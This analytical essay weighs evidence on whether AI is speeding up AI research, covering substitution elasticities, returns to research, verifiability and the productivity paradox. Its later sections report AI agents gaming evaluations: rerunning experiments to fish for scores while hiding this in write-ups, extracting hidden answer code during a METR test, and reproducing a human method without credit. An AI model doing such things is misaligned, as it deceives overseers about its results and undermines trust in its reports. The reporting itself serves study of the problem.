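Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used relative prices to estimate how readily AI companies substitute compute for labour. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. When labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. On this estimate, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, compute and labour would be good substitutes.

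Their second calculation assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so it uses the number of such experiments a company can run rather than its raw compute. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

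An invented example shows how both results can come from the same history. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need a thousand times as much of it. A full-scale experiment then costs a hundred times more. Meanwhile, companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. If raw compute is what matters, they spent more on something that had become cheaper, which suggests that they were using it to replace labour. If full-scale experiments are what matter, the extra spending went on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without it.

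The data give some reason to doubt the first calculation. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should hardly change the estimated elasticity, but doing so lowered it from 2.58 to about zero. The first result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, yet when they calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity dropped to 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

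The second calculation has a worse problem, because it assumes that the number of full-scale experiments a company can run did not change in a decade. That number is the company's research compute divided by the compute for one training run. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how headcounts moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be "badly wrong" if the ratio of research compute to training compute has changed a lot.

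Even the figure of one third is doubtful. If 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, the ratio of experiment compute to training compute would be nine, although the two sources may define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings on substitutability inconclusive.

An elasticity of substitution of exactly zero between labour and compute is hard to believe, because researchers can nearly always save some compute by thinking longer about which experiments to run. If the elasticity is between 0.5 and 1, and the exponent on labour is between one third and 0.7, making researchers twice as productive makes research roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast.

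### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers can learn little more from statistics on past spending and should run experiments instead. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much they improve algorithms. Another would check whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, laboratories can replace many large experiments with small ones. But checking this at the largest scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

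Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary the labour and compute their teams receive. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

The three answers together would be more informative than any one of them. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.46 and doubling compute multiplies it by 1.37. The product of these gains is 2, the same as the gain from doubling both. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, doubling either one alone helps less, and the product is less than the gain from doubling both. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, the separate gains are 1.38 and 1.29, which multiply to 1.78. Managers' guesses may be as unreliable as programmers'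 guesses about their own speed, but a laboratory could collect them in a week.

### Whether the loop could sustain itself

A large research speed-up leads to a runaway feedback loop only if AI also overcomes diminishing returns. Forethought argues that fully automated research could do this without extra chips. The argument depends on the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

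If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When r is above 1, the next doubling of efficiency requires less than twice the effort, so it takes less time than the last one. When r is below 1, it requires more than twice the effort, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

Forethought estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, not counting improvements made after pretraining. The cost of running models of equal performance halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021, but partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about 6 months for software efficiency. It concludes that software has probably improved faster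 than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

Ho and Whitfill find this plausible but far from established, because their estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models include some above 1 and some below. The easiest of their calculations to follow uses OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. On a logarithmic scale, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. With compute weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, research effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth in software efficiency by the growth in research effort gives an r of about 0.96.

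That figure assumes that labour and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows, a rule like Greenblatt's with a labour exponent of one third cuts r to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill say the same correction brings all their estimates below 1. If labour and compute are poorer substitutes than this rule assumes, the loop would almost certainly fail. Whitfill and Wu show that it could then run away only if each discovery made the next ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans would also accelerate without limit. They consider this fairly implausible.

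Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need, so a fixed stock of chips could support more of both. This helps if small experiments are enough, but not if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because better algorithms improve those models by as much as they improve the experiments. Compute might also be less of a limit if AI became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

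The data could also be biased against the loop. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI benefited from outside research, particularly from universities, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly. Including that research would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

Training time is a separate obstacle. Efficiency gains can shorten a training run, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each round of AI improving AI falls rapidly towards zero. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, so progress could accelerate dramatically without an explosion in this strict sense.

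### Naam's estimate of today's loop

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the loop will run away soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that it would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". The essay's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate is less pessimistic.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that each extra point on the index takes about 15% more software efficiency. They estimate r at about 1, so research effort must also grow by about 15% to keep up the pace. If a model that is one point better makes research 15% more productive, that gain provides the extra effort, and the loop can continue without more people or chips.

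Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from the gains engineers have reported since coding agents appeared, that each point has added about 9%. The loop would then have to become about 1.7 times stronger to reach the strength it needs. With the other values unchanged, Naam's figure would require each point to add only 1.5% to 3%. Allowing for scarce compute could account for this difference. If the 9% describes only researchers' own output, and labour has a weight of one third in research, total research effort rises by only 3% per point.

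| Estimate | What it describes | Strength (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | Fully automated research on fixed chips | above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI data for 2022–2025 | Fully automated research, no penalty for fixed compute | 0.96 |
| Ho and Whitfill, same data | Fully automated research, with a penalty for fixed compute | 0.32 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | AI's present help to human researchers | 0.6 |
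| Naam, September 2026 | The self-improvement loop, from current data | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Forethought and Naam could both be right about their own cases, because a loop that is weak while humans still do much of the research could strengthen once AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold may become reachable. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration a very loose first draft and say that the least certain link is how much a better model speeds up improvements in algorithms. They do not consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

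Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added evidence from inside the companies. Extrapolations from benchmarks suggest that AI can complete, with 80% success, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. If these internal figures are representative, forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate how much research AI can take over. But the internal figures do not measure how much faster the remaining humans work, so they are stronger evidence against an imminent runaway loop than against a present speed-up.

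### Lambert's friction

Nathan Lambert expects the loop to lose strength as AI development becomes more complicated. He predicted in Interconnects in March 2026 that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He borrows the idea of a complexity brake from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

Lambert's first source of friction is that agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error in predicting text, while a leading model has to improve in many ways at once. The second is that extra agents soon add little. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, which uses the same arithmetic as the example of researchers waiting for experiments. If agents can share 90% of a job, ten of them finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast. Similar models also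 tend to propose similar ideas. Narayanan, a co-author of the Princeton reliability study, similarly points out that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress in science has slowed by most measures.

Finally, people decide who gets compute, and no company is likely to hand billions of dollars' worth of it to agents working alone. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* made a similar argument in 2025 against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up many times over. A commenter replied that the scenario already allows for this, because it assumes only a fivefold gain from perfect coding agents, with larger gains only once AI can also do the messy parts of research. The commenter expects closer to threefold from coding alone.

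Some of Lambert's evidence is already out of date. In March he doubted that many people could find enough work for 300 to 400 agents a day. By September, in *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) described leading laboratories as using thousands of agents at once, "fairly productively". Diminishing returns may still set in, but at a much larger number of agents than he seemed to expect.

Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in "growth spurts" because AI will improve some parts of AI development before others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much compute as before, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Further improvements to that process alone could never raise the gain above twofold. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down until AI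 began to help with the other process. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

### Which repairs need large training runs

Compute and experiment time limit some fixes much more than others. If a developer can test a fix on an existing model in a few hours, faster researchers can try many more versions of it without using many chips. They gain much less if each test requires training a large model, because they spend most of their time waiting for the training to finish.

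The repairs that take the fewest resources don't change the model. Engineers can fix the software around it, connect it to a search tool or add a program that checks its citations. Claude's 800 fixes to API errors were repairs of this kind. Faster coding should speed up these repairs first, and by almost as much as it speeds up the coding.

Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure probably takes the next fewest resources. Developers can do it after pretraining by changing which answers they reward, so they don't have to build a new base model. They still need some compute and a good deal of judgement to avoid making the model refuse questions it could answer. Lambert writes that more than 90% of the difficulty in this stage of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in avoiding damage to other abilities.

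Adding knowledge to a model takes more resources. A developer can give the model access to documents, but if it has to recall rare facts by itself, it usually needs more data or a larger pretraining run. Doubling researchers' speed does little to shorten such a run, and developers get only a few chances a year to try again. Some proposed fixes for hallucination or prompt injection would require a new architecture. These fixes would benefit least from faster coding, because a laboratory would want to test the architecture at several sizes before a full training run.

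If AI is speeding up research while chips remain scarce, models should improve at admitting ignorance sooner than at recalling rare facts. Google's models fitted this pattern in early 2026. Anthropic's do not, since they have gained knowledge but still usually guess when they don't know an answer. A shortage of compute is a poor explanation for the guessing, since Google reduced it so quickly. Either Anthropic has given it low priority, or its faster researchers have not yet found a way to reduce it without losing something they value more.

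## Research problems whose results are hard to check

Even a laboratory with unlimited chips would have to work out whether its experiments had succeeded. A program can check some results in seconds, but others require an expert to read and think about them, and AI has so far sped up research of that second kind much less.

Whether results are easy to check matters first in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what led to right answers. Search also depends on a score, but it keeps the best attempts and leaves the model unchanged. For example, Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a small language model to a fixed error level in fewer steps. The agents started from 3,290 steps, knowing only that a better method existed, and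 could tell at once from the step count whether a change had helped.

Both methods require grading many attempts. A computer running a one-second test can grade 10,000 attempts in under three hours, while an expert who needs an hour for each would take about five working years.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares 22 domains and finds that whether a domain has such an improvement loop depends on whether a machine can check the results, not on how good models already are at the work. In five of the domains, models were competent but had no machine-checkable target. The paper's own classification of the domains affects this result, so it is suggestive at best.

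The public record of discoveries only partly fits the pattern. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, finds the sharpest acceleration in software vulnerabilities, where a working attack proves that the flaw is real. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, and AI has since settled problems much more famous than those it had settled when the note came out.

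METR found no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient, although a computer can score that work perfectly. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. So an automatic score makes fast progress possible but doesn't guarantee it. METR suggests that people may be spending far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on improving algorithms, or that laboratories may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

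### A ten-week project

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with four weeks of coding, three of running experiments and three of people judging what the results mean. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the project still takes 6.8 weeks.

| Change | Coding | Experiments | Judging | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Coding five times faster | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 6.8 | 1.47 |
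| Coding takes no time at all | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Coding five times faster, judging ten times faster | 0.8 | 3 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

This is Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to agents sharing a job. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 40% of a project's time (p = 0.4) and AI makes coding 5 times as fast (s = 5), the whole project becomes 1/0.68, or 1.47, times as fast. Speeding up the judging of results then becomes more valuable, because judging takes a larger share of the remaining time. Cutting judging time to 0.3 weeks would make the original project 1.37 times as fast, but it would make the project with AI coding 1.66 times as fast as it was with AI coding alone.

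Amdahl's law assumes that the project contains the same work as before. Kwa's formula, in which extra code can partly replace other work, gives a speed-up of 1.9 for the same fivefold gain in coding. Neither calculation accounts for the extra output that may need judging when coding is faster. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which favours letting agents work in unattended loops, concedes that such a loop "automates the typing, not the judgment", and that reviewing the output becomes a bigger bottleneck.

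### Which hallucinations a machine can catch

Some hallucinations are easy to check and others are hard. If a question has one short, known answer, such as a birthday, a program can compare the model's reply with it. If a model has summarised a document, another model can check each statement against the text, though it will make some mistakes. A long answer to an open question may contain dozens of claims with no answer key, so somebody has to look them up and decide which sources to trust. Conclusions are even harder to check, because experts often disagree about whether an experiment supports a claim.

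AI agents can already do useful work on fixing flaws when the results are easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten flaws in small models. Five agents worked on each flaw for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. One of the flaws was hallucination, defined as making claims that a supplied source did not support.

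Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged over three to five tests using a geometric mean. A method therefore scored zero if any one test showed no improvement. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), 82% for deception and 79% for prompt injection. They closed only 40% for hallucination, 39% for hiding uncertainty and 26% for sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

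Those last three flaws were among the four on which the agents made least progress, and all three concern truth. Deception also concerns truth, but a deceptive model already has the correct information and only has to output it. A model that hallucinates has to determine whether its claim is supported, which may be why training helped less. The ranking is rough because the flaws had different tests and the agents worked on different models.

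Closing 40% of the gap in two days is still fast. At about $4 an hour for each agent, running the models would have cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training. But Chen and colleagues note that picking the best of roughly 150 methods biases the score upwards, because some of the winner's lead is luck. A small model may also have simple defects that a leading developer would already have fixed. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the result approached the released model's scores on the ten flaws. Nearly matching Anthropic's own repairs is impressive, but it does not show that the agent could go beyond them.

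A single test is also not enough. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026) cites an experiment in the paper's appendix in which agents worked against only one test of prompt injection. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before training. When agents worked against several tests per flaw, the top method beat the untrained model on an additional, hidden test for all ten flaws.

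AI can speed up the repair of a flaw once people have built several good tests for it. Such tests are feasible for short factual questions and for answers based on supplied documents. They are much harder to build for long answers to open questions, since even OpenAI's fact-checking model often disagreed with human reviewers.

If AI is speeding up research, hallucination should fall first on questions with an answer key, where results are easy to check. The best models' errors on AA-Omniscience fell sharply in 2026, although Google and Anthropic could have achieved that without faster research. If errors on such tests had not fallen, that would have been fairly good evidence against a speed-up. Persistent false claims in long, open-ended answers are weaker evidence against one, because a laboratory would still have trouble removing them if its research had sped up mainly on checkable problems.

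### Two tests of AI doing open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions that had no answer key. The team includes several of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was whether researchers can break a model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

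The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of chips to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the usual six-point scale, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments, though nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Even the agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors.

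The agents lacked judgement about what to do when a hypothesis failed. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent tried a few signals from inside the tabular model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. This conclusion was a hallucination that no answer key would have caught. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called it "a huge leap".

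A separate AI reviewer objected to this claim. It never recommended accepting any of the drafts it read, and it raised many of the complaints that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the missing score for training models to do research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record as one that could tell good papers from bad.

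Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, a repeat of the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures. The agents worked alone, so the test doesn't measure how much they help a researcher who supplies the judgement.

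Epoch AI ran the other test, which did have an automatic score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on it.

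On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and accounting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, though neither fully solved the task and both had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement that method and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

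Even with an automatic score to measure success, the agents failed to find a good new idea, and the newer models struggled to make a known one work. Like METR's finding on algorithms, this suggests that the difficulty of checking results is only one of the limits on automated research.

However, Epoch AI compared the agents with only one human invention, and a different one might have been easier to match. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested the restricted version, the result may understate what Anthropic's staff can do with the model. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

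### Unreliable reports as a cause of slow research

Both of Epoch AI's original agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

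Repeating a run can make a useless method look good. Suppose chance alone varies scores with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten identical runs will then be about 1.5 points above the true average. A reader who sees only the best score will mistake this for an improvement, so Epoch AI's staff had to check every result themselves.

An unfixed flaw can therefore slow research as well as be a sign that it is slow. In the ten-week project, coding five times faster saves 3.2 weeks. But if people need six weeks instead of three to judge the results because they can't trust the agents' reports, the project still takes 9.8 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.02. If the reports were reliable enough to cut judging to 0.3 weeks, the speed-up would be 2.4 with the same coding tools.

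Like Epoch AI's agents, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR (2026) evaluated it in June. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. How METR treated such attempts greatly affected its estimate of the model's capability.

Even a low rate of cheating can require a lot of checking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Because nobody knew in advance which attempts involved cheating, a monitoring system had to examine all 1,601.

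AI can do part of this checking. In the Princeton experiments, subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught all five before they reached the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to fake a positive result and were surprised at how readily the agents gave up attractive claims. How much unreliable reports reduce the gain from AI depends on the model, the task and how much of the checking people have to do.

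Kwa's basic estimate leaves out the time researchers spend checking AI's output, because it assumes that AI doesn't affect their other work. If checking made them 20% less productive at that other work, his estimate of researcher uplift would fall from 2.83 to about 2.5. The results of METR's randomised trials already include the time programmers spend reviewing what AI wrote, so subtracting it from those results would count it twice.

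The argument from unfixed flaws is stronger in this form because it gives a reason to expect slow research. It also implies that fixing such a flaw could speed up research quickly. If a new model's reports became trustworthy, researchers could save weeks of judging results, even without writing code any faster.

### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) responds to METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Salvaggio accepts that models have become much better at coding and mathematics, but points out that developers train them directly on tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's evidence came largely from tasks of the same kind. Salvaggio argues that it therefore "does not follow" that models are also improving in the other ways that self-improvement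 would require. The main evidence for this argument is the failures in the Princeton experiments.

Reed (2026) had made a similar case in May in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed thinks that models become good at what they can practise, and that the practice data needed for most work do not exist. Even in coding, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a popular test. If a model passed 80% of the tasks, the maintainers would accept its solutions to only a little over 40% of them.

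These arguments show that gains need not carry over, but experiments have to settle whether they do. Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that gains can carry over. Methods that agents had developed using automatic tests also worked on larger models, and they reduced nearly all of the ten flaws when models were tested for bad behaviour in open-ended conversations. However, researchers already knew how to define these flaws.

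Models have also made progress on work that is hard to grade. Epoch AI gave them some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In a smaller attempt in February, AI had failed every task. The two attempts are not directly comparable, but a model that had improved only at coding and mathematics would probably not have scored 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still did not meet the standard for employees.

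Another reply to Salvaggio is that better graders will make more research checkable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that Salvaggio quotes, describes systems that write their own marking schemes, which are getting closer in quality to those written by experts. Other systems give evidence and a confidence level for each verdict. But according to the survey, the quality of whatever replaces human judgement limits how far a model can improve itself.

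*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that graders will improve fast enough. It describes six rounds of revisions to an AI judge's instructions. Four rounds of changes to what the judge should look for brought no progress, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. The paper warns that a system under enough pressure to score well will learn to satisfy the judge if that is easier than doing the task. It recommends giving the final say to mechanical checks, because persuasion can't affect their results.

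Hard-to-check results are a serious problem for research on hallucination. A model trained against an imperfect fact-checker might learn to make false claims that the checker cannot verify, and its measured error rate would fall even though readers were no better off. Mechanical checks can confirm that a citation exists or that a program runs, but they usually cannot determine whether an explanation is right.

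Salvaggio is probably right that nobody should assume a doubling on checkable tasks applies to all AI research. But the results from Epoch AI's staff tasks make it hard to believe that none of the improvement carries over to hard-to-check tasks. Repeating the same hard-to-check tasks with each new generation of models would show how much carries over, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run their test on more papers with stronger models.

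## What the computer productivity paradox shows about delayed effects

In *We'd Better Watch Out* (July 1987), the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman about the troubles of American manufacturing. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable machines had revolutionised factories but said they did not need to show any break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that productivity growth had slowed everywhere during the supposed revolution, even in Japan: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

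This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox, and both sides of the argument about AI can use it. Like Solow, sceptics look for the results of a much-praised technology and don't find them. Believers can reply that the computer's results did arrive, about eight years after the review. If faster AI research takes as long to show results, hallucination could persist for years without being evidence against the speed-up. Whether this reply works depends on what delayed the computer's benefits and whether the same causes apply inside an AI laboratory.

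### Growth before and after 1995

Labour productivity is output per hour of work, adjusted for inflation. In the United States it grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% from 1979 to 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. The slow period includes the arrival of the personal computer. Growth then rose to about 3% a year before falling back:

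| Period | Average yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.4% |
| 1979–1997 | 1.2% |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

The last two figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The government revises these statistics for years, and the table mixes older and newer editions, so small differences between periods mean little.

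The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making computers and using information technology accounted for about two thirds of the acceleration in productivity growth in the late 1990s. A sceptic in 1987 was right that computers' effect did not show up in the productivity statistics, but would have been wrong to forecast that it never would.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, accepts that these gains were real but stresses that they were brief. He says electricity, the combustion engine and related inventions raised growth for about half a century, while computers raised it for about a decade. Starr, reviewing a more optimistic book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, also noted that recent technology had not brought sustained gains.

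The table supports Gordon on how long the faster growth lasted, but even a brief acceleration permanently raises the level of output per hour. After nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5%, output per hour is about 14% higher than it would have been, and it stays higher if growth then returns to the old rate.

### Why economists could not find the gains

Computing power in the US economy grew more than a hundredfold between 1970 and the early 1990s. In *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, Brynjolfsson (1993) reviewed the attempts to find its effects on productivity and grouped the possible explanations for the paradox into four categories.

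The first was mismeasurement. Official statistics leave the convenience of an all-night cash machine out of a bank's output. If customers write fewer cheques because of the machine, the bank's measured productivity can even fall. Gordon and Martin Baily found that correcting errors of this kind in the figures for finance, insurance and property would add 2.3% a year to that sector's productivity from 1973 to 1987.

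The benefits might also lag behind the spending. Many executives expected to wait up to five years for a return, and a study Brynjolfsson co-wrote found that the strongest effects on how firms were organised came after two to three years.

The other two explanations were more pessimistic. Computers might help a firm take customers from its rivals without raising total output, or managers might be spending the money badly. One study of US manufacturing found that each extra dollar spent on information technology brought in only about 80 cents of value.

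Brynjolfsson suspected that mismeasurement explained most of the paradox. The revival in productivity growth after 1995 makes that less convincing, because the computer's benefits would have had to start appearing in statistics that had left them out for two decades. The revival also counts against redistribution and bad management as complete explanations, since neither gives a reason to expect a later rise.

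Brynjolfsson also showed that computers could have been a good investment without having a detectable effect on economic growth. The stock of information technology was worth about 10% of national output. If it earned a return of 20% a year, it would have raised output by 2%. That increase would have built up over about 30 years, adding less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, too little to separate from everything else that affects an economy.

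Oliner and Sichel reached a similar conclusion in 1994. Computers made up only about 2% of the capital stock, the equipment and buildings that businesses own. In standard growth accounting, an input's contribution to growth is its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. If computers account for 1% of national income and businesses own 20% more of them each year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth, even though their number doubles in less than four years. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999), Triplett's list of common explanations begins with this one, that computers were not "everywhere" in an economic sense.

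This explanation fits the later history well. Oliner and Sichel found a small effect in 1994 and a large one in 2000, after businesses had spent several more years buying computers.

### Electric motors in factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David argued that electric motors had gone through a similar delay. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Steam engines provided about 80% around the turn of the century (Devine 1983).

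In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright put electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity also rose late. Their measure is total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including machines as well as labour. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

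A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central engine through heavy overhead shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often kept much of this arrangement and used each motor to turn a shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Firms could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order the work was done, and change one department without stopping the rest. But scrapping a steam-powered factory that still worked was rarely profitable, so many owners waited until they had reason to build a new one.

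David and Wright attribute the boom to the end of mass immigration from Europe as well as to electricity. After immigration fell, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. Someone who attributes the whole boom of the 1920s to electric motors therefore overestimates what a delayed technology can do by itself.

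Newer research also questions where the delay came from. *Powering Up productivity* uses US county data from 1890 to 1940 to compare places near early hydroelectric plants with places further away, and energy-intensive industries with those that used little energy. It finds that the gains from electricity were "rapid and long-lasting". *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that factories with electric power became more productive than those without it.

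If these studies are right, factories that adopted electricity did not wait decades to benefit, and the national figures rose late mainly because most factories adopted it late. The comparison is therefore less useful to an organisation that has already adopted a technology and seen no benefit.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson later worked with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson on a theory that combines delay and mismeasurement. To benefit from a major new technology, a firm has to retrain people and redesign how they work. This is an investment, like building a factory, but statisticians mostly count it as a cost. Measured productivity therefore falls while the firm invests and rises steeply when the investment pays off, forming a curve shaped roughly like the letter J.

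Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. In the second year, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around a new technology. In the third year, those ten return to production and everyone produces 5% more than before.

| Year | Staff producing | Staff reorganising | Measured output | Output if reorganisation counts as investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
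| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 105 |

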